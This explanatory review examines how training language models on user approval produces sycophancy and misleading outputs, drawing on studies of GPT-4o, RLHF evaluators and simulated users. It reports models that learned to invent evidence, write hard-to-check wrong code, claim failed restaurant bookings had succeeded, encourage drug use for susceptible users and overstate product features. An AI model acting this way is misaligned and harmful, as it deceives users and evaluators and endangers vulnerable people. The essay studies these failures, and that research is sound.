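The two accounts also differ slightly on how new the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks was. According to the first, OpenAI generally uses this data to teach its models, while according to the second, this update added a reward signal based on it. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the clicks in some other way, such as to choose training examples.

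The technology site MacStories, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, directed readers to examples that the writers Simon Willison and Ethan Mollick had gathered, and to another possible cause of the behaviour, a change in the system prompt. OpenAI did first respond with a new system prompt. But instructions can restrain a habit that a model learned in training, so even if the new prompt worked, that wouldn't show that the old one had caused the problem.

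OpenAI could isolate the effect of the clicks by retraining the update without them. Meta's experiment with hearts came closer to this because the researchers varied the weight on user reactions. Its result makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible, but we can't use it to measure how much of GPT-4o's flattery came from clicks.

OpenAI also published no figures for how much approval rose or quality fell. The evidence that approval rose is that users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, and the evidence that quality fell is that OpenAI judged the model's behaviour contrary to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should act. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion scores don't provide these figures either, since they come from a GPT-4o version released a month earlier. We have to turn to experiments for numbers on agreement and approval.

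### Who was in the wrong?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorse what a user has done or plans to do. On general questions asking for advice, human replies endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 points higher, at about 87%. (The article says "48% more", which could mean a much smaller gap. But a news summary, Briefly's *Chats with sycophantic AI make you less kind to others*, gives about 40% for humans and more than 80% for most models, which fits a difference in percentage points.)

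These percentages cover only replies that clearly affirmed the action or clearly didn't. The typical model gave such a reply to 885 of 3,027 questions, so most replies took no clear side.

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's voters had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. This choice of posts sets the human rate at zero, so any disagreement with the voters counts against a model, even if it is well reasoned. Cheng and colleagues checked that their result held against other baselines, such as the judgements of paid online workers. A third set of statements described deception, law-breaking and other harmful acts. When the models took a side on these, they endorsed the act 47% of the time.

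Three randomized experiments with 2,405 Americans followed. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or agreed with the voters that it was wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight turns. Everyone then rated themselves and the AI's replies on seven-point scales. The table shows the differences in ratings between people who got agreement and people who got disagreement.

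| | Imagined conflict, tone also varied | Imagined conflict, stated source also varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

People the AI agreed with were also about 13% more willing to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those the AI had disagreed with apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had agreed with.

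The imagined conflicts are better evidence of exploited approval than the live chats, because people gave higher ratings to the reply that contradicted an outside verdict. In the live chats, nobody heard the other side of the story. Some participants may have been in the right, and a model that told them so would have deserved its rating. But the researchers assigned agreement at random, so the model can't have agreed mainly with the participants who were right.

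Two further results help separate approval from influence. In the first experiment, a warm and human-like tone had no detectable effect on quality ratings or on how right people felt, which is weak evidence against the idea that a friendly opening wins approval by itself. In the second, the researchers told participants that either a person or an AI had written the reply. Participants rated identical replies 0.64 points higher in quality when told that a person had written them, but the label had no detectable effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Higher approval therefore doesn't necessarily make a reply more persuasive, at least when the increase comes from something outside the text.

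Cheng and colleagues' experiments had no neutral group, so they can't show whether agreement made people surer of themselves or disagreement made them less sure. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. Developers would face the same incentive either way, since the agreeable reply gets the better rating. But the distinction matters for the critics' claim that a model can win approval without changing any belief. If the disagreeing replies caused all of the difference, the agreeable ones wouldn't have changed people's beliefs.

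### Agreement compared with talking about pets

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a study of political conversations, included the missing comparison. It reported three experiments with 3,285 participants in total. The first randomly divided 1,083 Americans into four groups (described in Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*). One group discussed gun control with a GPT-4o chatbot instructed to validate their view, and a second with one that questioned it. A third discussed it with GPT-4o without added instructions, and a control group talked to GPT-4o about owning dogs and cats. Before and after the conversation, participants rated how much they agreed with gun control and how certain they were. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people, the newer GPT-5,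 and the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeing chatbots had the opposite effects. People preferred the sycophantic ones and chose to interact with them. They also came away with a higher opinion of their own intelligence and empathy relative to other people. So a chatbot that wins approval by agreeing with users can also strengthen their beliefs.

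The third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, with 1,183 people, complicates this by separating two things that an agreeable chatbot usually does together: presenting facts that support the user's view and telling the user that the view is a good one. Some chatbots gave facts, and others only validated or disagreed. The one-sided facts were the main reason attitudes became more extreme and certain, while validation was the main reason for people's enjoyment.

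If users rate replies by how much they enjoy them, training on those ratings would reward the praise in a sycophantic reply, which does less to change beliefs than the facts do. This supports the critics, because a model could earn a thumbs up with praise alone. But a chatbot asked about gun control will usually give some facts, and one trained to please will tend to pick those the user likes. Approval-based training could then harden political views as a side effect, even if the facts added nothing to the rating.

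Ratings of bias would do little to stop this, because participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, people saw the AIs arguing for and against a theory as about equally biased. Those participants were unsure about their theories, whereas many people hold firm views on abortion or gun control. Agreement may distort ratings more when someone already has a definite opinion, though the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

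People can prefer agreement without mistaking it for good advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) let people choose among styles of AI response. A majority preferred the sycophantic style because it made them feel most understood, not because its advice was better. For someone who wants comfort after a bad day, feeling understood may be a large part of what makes a reply good. Someone deciding whether to leave a job also needs good advice, and a developer can't tell from a thumbs up whether it is rewarding good advice or the feeling of being understood.

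### Does more agreement keep paying?

Training on approval might make a model slightly more agreeable, or so agreeable that it never corrects anyone. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their system prompts. The "objective" version had instructions to judge claims on their merits while staying respectful, an ordinary version had no added instructions, and the other two had instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic.

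The researchers first tested accuracy on factual questions while a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer. Then 200 people each talked with one of the versions about three policies: content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. "Strengthened" in the table means an opinion moved further from neutral.

| Version | Accuracy after pressure | Opinion changed | Opinion strengthened | Confidence fell |
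|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

People rated the objective version lowest. It scored 0.78 points below the ordinary version for respect, 0.64 below for satisfaction and 0.52 below for trust, all on five-point scales. But they didn't reward extra sycophancy. The strongly sycophantic version scored about 0.03 points higher than the ordinary one for respect and 0.12 lower for satisfaction, and both differences could easily be chance.

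The ordinary version may already have been agreeable enough. On three standard tests it took the user's side between 72% and 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. If the ratings are typical, approval-based training would make a less agreeable model more agreeable, but only up to a point. That is less alarming than training that keeps rewarding more flattery. However, the ratings barely changed as accuracy under pressure fell from 60% to 9%, so a model that drifted in that direction for some other reason would lose little approval.

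The participants never saw those factual questions, so the study doesn't show that they would approve of wrong answers. The instructions also changed both the objective version's manner and its disagreement, so participants may have disliked the manner more. In a separate experiment, another 198 people used the same four versions to get feedback on emails they had written, and an AI grader found no detectable difference in the quality of the final drafts. For tasks like this, the more agreeable versions didn't clearly leave users worse off, though short emails may be too easy for candid criticism to make much difference.

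The opinion results only partly support the claim that agreement hardens beliefs. Opinions strengthened in 19% of discussions with the objective version and in 26% to 28% with the other versions. With about 150 discussions per version, and three from each person, that gap could be due to chance. The strongly sycophantic version strengthened opinions no more than the ordinary version did, and people's confidence fell more often with it. On average, confidence rose by 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no clear difference between versions. Talking about a policy may itself make people surer of their views, and the study had no group that talked about something else to test this.

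Most of the models Cheng and colleagues tested are now old, and the review by Wu, Li and colleagues found few comparable measurements for the newest ones. The 72% to 80% agreement rates for GPT-5.4-mini suggest that the tendency to agree continued after OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, though they come from one small model.

### Reversing a belief, strengthening it or leaving it alone

These studies disagree partly because "changing someone's mind" can mean several things. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring two of them separately in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*. A *belief switch* happens when someone crosses from one side of an issue to the other. A *belief shift* is any movement towards or away from the AI's position. For example, someone who goes from 70 to 85 out of 100 after the AI agrees with them has had a belief shift but not a belief switch.

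The researchers showed 304 people short AI responses to factual claims and opinions, varying the responses' level of detail and confidence. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident responses also shifted beliefs but were less likely to make people switch sides. A study that counted only people who switched sides would therefore have underestimated the effect of a confident tone, which a model can easily adopt.

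The persuasion experiments on politics used a continuous scale, so they can detect shifts. But they look only for movement towards an assigned stance, and a sycophantic model has no fixed stance, since it argues for gun control with one user and against it with the next. Here is what might happen to four invented users who each talk to a model that agrees with them:

| | Before | After | Distance from 50, before | Distance from 50, after |
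|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 20 | 14 | 30 | 36 |
| User 2 | 40 | 36 | 10 | 14 |
| User 3 | 60 | 64 | 10 | 14 |
| User 4 | 80 | 86 | 30 | 36 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 20 | 25 |

All four have hardened their views, but the average opinion hasn't moved. If a control group also stayed at 50, the usual calculation would give a persuasive effect of zero. To detect the hardening, researchers have to measure each person's movement relative to their starting view, as Rathje and colleagues did with extremity. The same ambiguity affects one of Naveed and Fain's results. Compared with the ordinary version, the objective version moved people 0.36 points towards disagreeing with the policies. Supporters may have softened, opponents may have hardened, or both.

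Even a correct measure of extremity misses some hardening of views. A person can stay at 80 while going from fairly sure to completely sure, and someone who starts at 100 can't score any higher. Also asking how certain people are would detect the change in the first person and probably in the second.

| What happens to the belief | Example | Would a standard persuasion experiment detect it? |
|---|---|---|
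| It reverses | 40 becomes 60 | Yes, if the model was arguing for that side |
| It strengthens | 70 becomes 80 | Yes, if the model was arguing for that side; no, if it agrees with everyone and opposite movements cancel out |
| Only certainty rises | 80 stays 80, "fairly sure" becomes "completely sure" | No, unless researchers also ask about certainty |
| Nothing changes | 70 stays 70 | It correctly finds no effect, but can't tell this apart from the row above |

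The eight-week study of covert persuasion can't show how eight weeks of agreement would have affected users, because its chatbot always argued against them. Google DeepMind's manipulation study did count strengthened views separately, but pleasing users was not its model's goal.

The critics are right that a model can win approval without changing anyone's opinion, and praise without facts may change beliefs very little. But Rathje and colleagues found that approval won by agreement can strengthen existing beliefs, so critics would be wrong to conclude that it has no effect on them. An experiment that measures only movement towards an assigned stance could easily miss this.

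The direction in which researchers measure belief change also affects *r*, the correlation between approval and that change. Suppose a user opposes a four-day week and prefers replies that agree with her. Those replies probably move her further towards her own view, so *r* is positive if researchers count movement in that direction, but negative, with the same replies and ratings, if they count movement towards supporting a four-day week. Researchers who reported only the negative figure might conclude that training on her approval would make the model less persuasive, when it would make her more certain of what she already thought.

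## Evaluators misled after training on human preferences: the 2024 study and the attempt to repeat it

Unlike most of the sycophancy experiments, the 2024 study by Wen and colleagues used tasks with known answers. The researchers trained models on stand-ins for human approval, then had people evaluate outputs from before and after the training. The study tests more directly than any persuasion experiment whether training makes a model exploit approval. A later attempt to repeat part of it found serious problems with the original training.

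### Two tasks and three reward signals

The first task was reading comprehension, with questions from the QuALITY data set. Its passages average about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words. For each question, the model chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argued for its choice. The second task was to write a Python program that solved a given problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the problem's unit tests, which run it on particular inputs and check the results. Problems had 34 tests on average.

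The researchers taught two small open models the tasks from examples, then used reinforcement learning with three rewards. For the reading task, they tried two reward models. The task-specific one learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments, taken from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The general one learned from 38,716 choices that visitors to the Arena website had made between two responses.

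For programming, the researchers had too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so they designed a reward that imitated evaluators' habits. In a pilot study, people had judged each program by writing two or three simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest unit tests and 0 otherwise. No ratings went into this reward, so it isn't approval-based training in the strict sense. But its correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

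Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, evaluated the reading answers. Ten engineering and computer science students evaluated the programs. The researchers had hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, and dropped those who did badly in a practice round, for example by agreeing blindly with the model. Evaluators had three minutes for each reading answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

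The screening and bonuses should have made the evaluators harder to fool than a typical user who clicks thumbs up. But the time limit made them easier to fool, because most people need about 15 minutes to read 3,800 words.

### More approval without more correct answers

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
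| Change in correctness | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Share of evaluators' judgements that were wrong | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, although the models barely improved at the tasks. The false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators judged correct, rose by 18 to 24 percentage points. Wen and colleagues calculated it only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it can't have risen just because the model failed on different questions.

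After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators judged its answers less accurately than chance. Part of this may be because the researchers counted "I'm not sure" as a rejection, so an unsure evaluator was marked wrong whenever the answer was right.

Carelessness doesn't explain the results, because evaluators spent the full three minutes reading answers from both versions, and slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540). The error rate rose for most evaluators, not just a gullible few: 71% with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming. The programming result is the least certain statistically because it depends on only ten people.

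The trained models' mistakes were harder to spot. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, the model made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

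Wrong programs from the trained model often passed every test the evaluator wrote. They were also harder to read, so evaluators had trouble finding the mistake in the code. One such program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear layout let evaluators find the error.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward and tested them on 160 of the questions. These models gave more correct outputs, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the other rewards. On the reading task, people were often unsure about the answers, probably because training hadn't rewarded the model for explaining them well. Reinforcement learning alone therefore doesn't explain the misleading outputs, since the choice of reward made a large difference.

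### Approval recorded as a belief

In this study, evaluators' approval was their confidence that an output was correct, so approval and belief about the response were a single variable. This makes the result easy to interpret, because anyone who approved of a wrong answer thought it was right.

The result on the reading task also resembles a persuasion effect, since training had made the model better at convincing people of false claims about the passage.

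In the 2024 study, the correlation *r* between approval and belief change was close to 1 because of how the researchers asked the question. A friendly tone, for example, could raise approval only by making the evaluator more confident that the answer was correct. In an ordinary rating task, someone might prefer a reply for its friendly tone while doubting its conclusion, so the study can't be used to estimate *r* for a thumbs up.

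Wen and colleagues' figures are all compatible with the critics' claim that models can win approval without persuading anyone, since the study didn't include that kind of approval. The study also doesn't show how much an argument changed evaluators' views, because no group of evaluators answered the questions from the passage alone.

### Stories cut to 482 tokens

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, originally meant to build on the 2024 study. They ran its code for the reading task with the general reward model, and at first reward rose during training and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original study. Then they noticed that their trained models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time. Even the original study's starting model, before any reinforcement learning, answered "B" 88.5% of the time.

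A model that always picks the same letter will be right about half the time if the correct answers are evenly split between A and B. The original model's accuracy was about 52% before training and 50% afterwards, so it may have been guessing throughout.

A possible explanation is in the code, which cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the model. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, with none of the story.

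So the model usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check it, but the model could still learn to sound right. The human evaluators had the whole passage, so they were better judges than the reward model that was meant to represent them.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. They had to switch from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 couldn't process texts that long. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. To see which changes mattered, they also tested the new model and instructions with the shortened stories.

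| Run | What the model and reward model saw | Accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | Shortened story; no story | About 52% to 50% |
| New model and instructions | Full story; full story | 49% to 72% |
| New model and instructions | Shortened story; no story | Stayed close to chance |

With the full story, reward and accuracy rose together, the opposite of the original result. Chandna and colleagues say the original problem was "entirely due to" the missing text. But when they cut the stories again (last row), accuracy still didn't fall as the reward rose, so the new model or instructions must have contributed to the change.

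Their definition of the problem was also stricter than the one used here, because it required reward to rise *and* accuracy to fall. A model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays at chance is still exploiting its reward model. The last run may be an example, if its reward rose.

### What the rerun leaves open

The rerun covered one of the three set-ups and had no human evaluators. It shows that a model can become more accurate under this kind of training, but not whether its remaining mistakes become more convincing. If both happened, evaluators could still accept fewer wrong answers in total. Suppose they accept 47% of wrong answers before training and 70% afterwards, as they did in the original study with the general reward. If the model's wrong answers fell from 51 to 28 out of 100, the number evaluators accepted would fall from about 24 to about 20.

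The programming task had similar but milder problems. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the model to write dense, hard-to-read code. Chandna and colleagues didn't retrain this model and said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design. They argued that people with little time can't check every answer against a long article, so a reward model that doesn't see the story imitates realistic supervision. Judges in earlier experiments hadn't seen the story either. The researchers also pointed out that they had never instructed the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception. They added that popular training software often shortens texts, and that companies with less computing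 power than the leading labs may have the same problem.

The reply's point about hurried supervision is reasonable, since this is a real weakness of approval-based training. But the judges in those earlier experiments had help that the reward model lacked, such as software that checked quotes against the story. The reply's case for also withholding the story from the model answering the question is weaker, because a developer who found this fault would normally fix it. The original article described its training as standard and mentioned neither limitation, so readers could not account for them.

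### What survives

The human results still stand, because the critique contains no objection to which answers evaluators accepted. A model trained against a crude stand-in for human judgement produced wrong answers that fooled people who had taken no part in the training and could look at the passage. This matters because a trick that works on a reward model could have been obvious to a person.

Wen and colleagues report that the models trained on true correctness became more accurate, which provides some further support. If these models were also trained on shortened stories, there was still something to learn, perhaps from the few stories that contained the answer or from clues in the wording, but training with the two reward models did not teach it.

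The study no longer supports the claim that standard approval-based training has this effect, and its effect sizes may be much too large. According to Premise 4 of the argument for exploited approval, misleading a rater becomes easier relative to doing the task well. On the reading task, the researchers had accidentally made doing the task well almost impossible. When Chandna and colleagues removed that obstacle, giving correct answers became a good way to earn the reward.

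The result therefore applies best where neither the model nor the rater has the evidence. Suppose a chatbot fails to open a long contract but summarizes it anyway for a user who hasn't read it. Training on that user's approval could reward a plausible but made-up summary. The result applies less well when the model can read the contract, especially if the rater can too.

Chandna and colleagues doubt that the 2024 study shows how often people are misled when developers train on paid annotators' judgements. They don't dispute the general risk, and they accept that training on users' own feedback has misled people in practice.

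### When persuasive skill made judges more accurate

Khan and colleagues used the same reading questions to test whether persuasive models could help people find the truth. The models saw the story, but the judges never did. In a *debate*, two copies of a model argued for opposite answers. In a *consultancy*, one model argued for an assigned answer, which was correct half the time. Software marked any quote that matched the story exactly, and the researchers told judges to trust only those quotes.

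To make the models more persuasive, the researchers used best-of-n selection with up to 32 versions of each argument. Another model, which didn't have the story, picked the version most likely to convince a judge. This selection optimized for approval, again measured as a judge's belief about the answer, regardless of which answer was correct.

More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. In debates, models argued better for the correct answer than for the wrong one, and this advantage grew with their skill. Among consultants, selection helped those defending wrong answers more than those defending correct ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending correct answers, which left more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

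| Help the judge received | Human judges' accuracy | AI judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The human judges saw only the most persuasive models, so we don't know whether the judges' accuracy also changed with the models' skill. But people were more accurate after hearing from a single highly persuasive consultant than with no help, even though the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. So greater persuasive skill doesn't necessarily make people's judgements worse.

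The checked quotes were probably a large part of the reason. When the researchers removed the quotes and left only arguments, AI judges became less accurate in both formats, because a model defending a wrong answer could lie more easily. Wen and colleagues' model could invent quotes freely, and evaluators had three minutes to check them against a long passage.

The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study also saw a single argument with nobody to challenge it, which makes their task more like a consultancy than a debate. The same is true of a user who clicks thumbs up on one reply. Paid raters often compare two responses, but this isn't a debate either, because both responses may contain the same mistake and neither is written to point out errors in the other.

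Debate's advantage over a single adviser may also be smaller in practice. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of ways to help people supervise AI, points out that earlier experiments found this advantage when the adviser was wrong half the time. A capable model that chooses its own answer is often right. The researchers knew of no published test in which any of these supervision methods had beaten simply consulting a modern model that chooses its own answer.

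### Later tests with human evaluators

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people's judgements of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. They asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, with the model acting as debater or consultant. They intended the consultancy to represent the kind of supervision that approval-based training relies on.

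After a debate, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After a consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so someone who always believed it would have scored about 50%. People apparently couldn't tell when to believe it. The nine-point gap between the final scores for debate and consultancy could also be due to chance, because the percentages imply groups of only about 90 and 80 people.

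Explanations can make people more willing to accept an AI's answer, even without any training on approval. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people earned a bonus for correctly judging whether an AI's answers were right. They accepted more answers when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. Each version of the experiment had only 25 participants. If the effect is real, a model could gain approval by attaching an explanation to every answer, including the wrong ones.

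A model's past performance can have a similar effect. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that an AI adviser with a helpful track record became more persuasive, even though it was wrong on half of the final questions. People also rated helpful AI advisers as more reliable and less deceptive. A helpful record did not make human advisers more persuasive or raise their reliability ratings. An AI model's accurate early answers could therefore lead evaluators to give its later answers undeserved approval. Evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study couldn't make this mistake because they didn't know which model wrote each output.

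These three studies didn't train a model, but Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a model to solve school mathematics problems in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced a smaller model. In the "sneaky" role, it earned a reward for wrong solutions that convinced the smaller model. People with limited time then checked the solutions.

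As training went on, people became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky ones. The model was learning to be convincing in both roles, and whether this helped people depended on what else the reward required. The result also confirms that solutions that mislead an AI judge can mislead people too, and this experiment didn't have the missing text that undermined the reading task.

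Rewarding correctness alone produced accurate solutions that people found hard to check. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were likewise often unsure about answers from the model trained on correctness. A developer who wants people to be able to check a model's work may therefore need to reward convincing explanations, but only when the answer is correct. Kirchner and colleagues could do this because they knew the answer to every problem.

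The researchers deliberately rewarded wrong answers when training their sneaky model, so it shows that training can give a model the ability to mislead people, but not that ordinary approval-based training will. Chandna and colleagues trained their corrected model more realistically, but no published test has had human evaluators judge its answers.

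## Training on simulated user feedback

To test approval-based training on real users, researchers would have to release a model, collect thousands of ratings, retrain it and release it again. This would also be unethical if they suspected that the model would learn to give dangerous advice. Some researchers have therefore used language models to simulate users. This lets them observe what training does when raters have a particular weakness, although the ratings are not approval in the strict sense because no person gives them.

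### Four ways to please a simulated user

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, mainly trained a small Llama model that already had safety training. Another copy of the same model played the users in three of their four settings, and GPT-4o-mini played them in the fourth. The simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples to imitate and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples to avoid. They updated the model on both, had it hold new conversations, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

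Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one therapy conversation, a chef who had survived an overdose asked about taking heroin before a food critic's visit, and the trained model called it a great idea. The last column of the table below classifies how the model won approval in each setting.

| Setting | What the model learned to do | Average rating, before and after | How it won approval |
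|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy chat | Encourage drug use, theft and other harmful plans | 4.3 to 8.6 | Encouraging an existing wish |
| Political questions | Agree with the user, however extreme the view | 6.8 to 9.6 | Agreeing with an existing view |
| Advice on a risky choice | Play down the risks | 8.4 to 9.5 | Changing an undecided user's view |
| Booking assistant | Hide failed bookings | 2.9 to 8.3 | Creating a false belief about what it had done |

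Only the advice setting resembles a persuasion experiment. The simulated users began unsure about something like skipping their medication, and GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely they were to go ahead after reading the model's reply. Training the model made users much more likely to go ahead. Training rewarded this because the researchers had arranged for users who went ahead to enjoy it, which raised their later ratings.

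### A booking that always fails

In one booking conversation, a user asks for a table for two at a rooftop restaurant for an anniversary. The model sends the request to the booking system and gets an error message that the user can't see. The original model would usually admit to a problem, but the trained model says it has reserved the table and wishes the couple a wonderful time.

The user approves because they are wrong about what the model did, as with the robot hand and the hidden error messages in Lang and colleagues' example. A persuasion experiment about whether the restaurant was worth visiting could find no effect.

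The researchers made the trick easy to find. They told the simulated rater that the user "doesn't like errors" and told the model that users wouldn't know about an error unless it mentioned one. Every booking also failed, so the model couldn't complete the task honestly. The model in the 2024 study was in a similar position, because it had to answer questions about stories it couldn't fully see.

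Making the booking system more reliable wouldn't remove the incentive to lie, however. The model could still see which bookings had failed, and it would still get a better rating for lying about them than for admitting the failure. A real couple would find out at the restaurant, but by then they might already have clicked thumbs up.

### Two users in a hundred

Many people who ask a chatbot for help with gambling want it to talk them out of gambling. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two types of user. They told the simulated rater that susceptible users wanted the chatbot to affirm their harmful plans, and that the others wanted it to advise against them. Notes at the start of each conversation described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

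Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while behaving well with everyone else. In one example, a restaurant owner regretted shouting at his staff and his wife. The model offered to help him explore the causes of his anger when the notes described him as open to feedback, but told him to yell more often when they described him as easily influenced.

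The ratings show why the model had to tell users apart. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Version of the model | Rating from susceptible users | Rating from other users | Average if 2% are susceptible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Trained only with susceptible users | 8.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Trained with 2% susceptible users | 6.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

Given these ratings, a model that encouraged everyone's harmful plans would get a higher average rating than the original only if more than about 55% of users were susceptible. A model that can recognize susceptible users can encourage only their harmful plans and avoid lower ratings from everyone else. The 0.4-point rise in its average rating also looks like an ordinary improvement, because nearly nine-tenths of it comes from the other 98% of users.

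The model didn't need much insight into people to do this. In later tests, half the users were susceptible, and the only clue in the notes was whether the user liked red or blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster from this arbitrary clue than from descriptions of gullible users. It made more mistakes when the clues were subtle or appeared only in the user's second message, giving harmful replies in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with others.

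This kind of targeting is a risk mainly when developers train on feedback from users. A model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will rate its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general.

### Safeguards that changed the trick

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into the training data. Even at 75% of the data, these did little to reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting. But they did improve results on a safety test that measured the share of prompts producing at least one toxic completion in 25 attempts. That share was 12% for the original model and 4% for the model trained with safety examples. A developer relying on that test would have thought the model had become safer. The version trained with 2% susceptible users also looked normal on tests of toxicity and sycophancy.

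The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations from the training examples. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the therapy and political settings, the judge caught most of the harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones the judge let through.

In the booking setting, the judge could see the failed requests and had instructions to treat hidden errors as deception. The model stopped claiming it had made bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but wondered whether reading subtitles for several films would be tiring. The model agreed that it could be, suggested trying a shorter film first, and never mentioned the booking error.

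The safeguard led the model to win approval by encouraging a doubt the user already had, instead of creating a false belief about its own actions. A persuasion experiment might detect the new trick by asking people before and after the conversation how much they wanted to go to the festival, but it would have missed the old one. The relationship between approval and persuasion can therefore depend on which tricks a developer has already blocked.

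### The marketplace

The simulated users in these experiments had instructions to like particular things. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined models trained with simulated customers whose main weakness was that they couldn't see the product details, which is often true of real customers too.

In this marketplace task, a customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks a chatbot which of three options has it. The chatbot has a list of each product's features, but some are marked "not specified". The researchers trained a small Llama model to satisfy customers and compared what it said about the cheapest option before and after training.

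| What the product details said about the feature | Chatbot claimed the product had it, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, more than 80% of replies received the top rating of 5. This was a 48% increase according to the article, but it's unclear whether that means percentage points or a relative increase, so the share before training could have been about a third or a little over half. An AI judge also found more misleading language. Paltering, which means misleading people with true but selective statements, rose by 57.8%, unverified claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8%, and vague qualifiers such as "may" and "some" by 26.8%.

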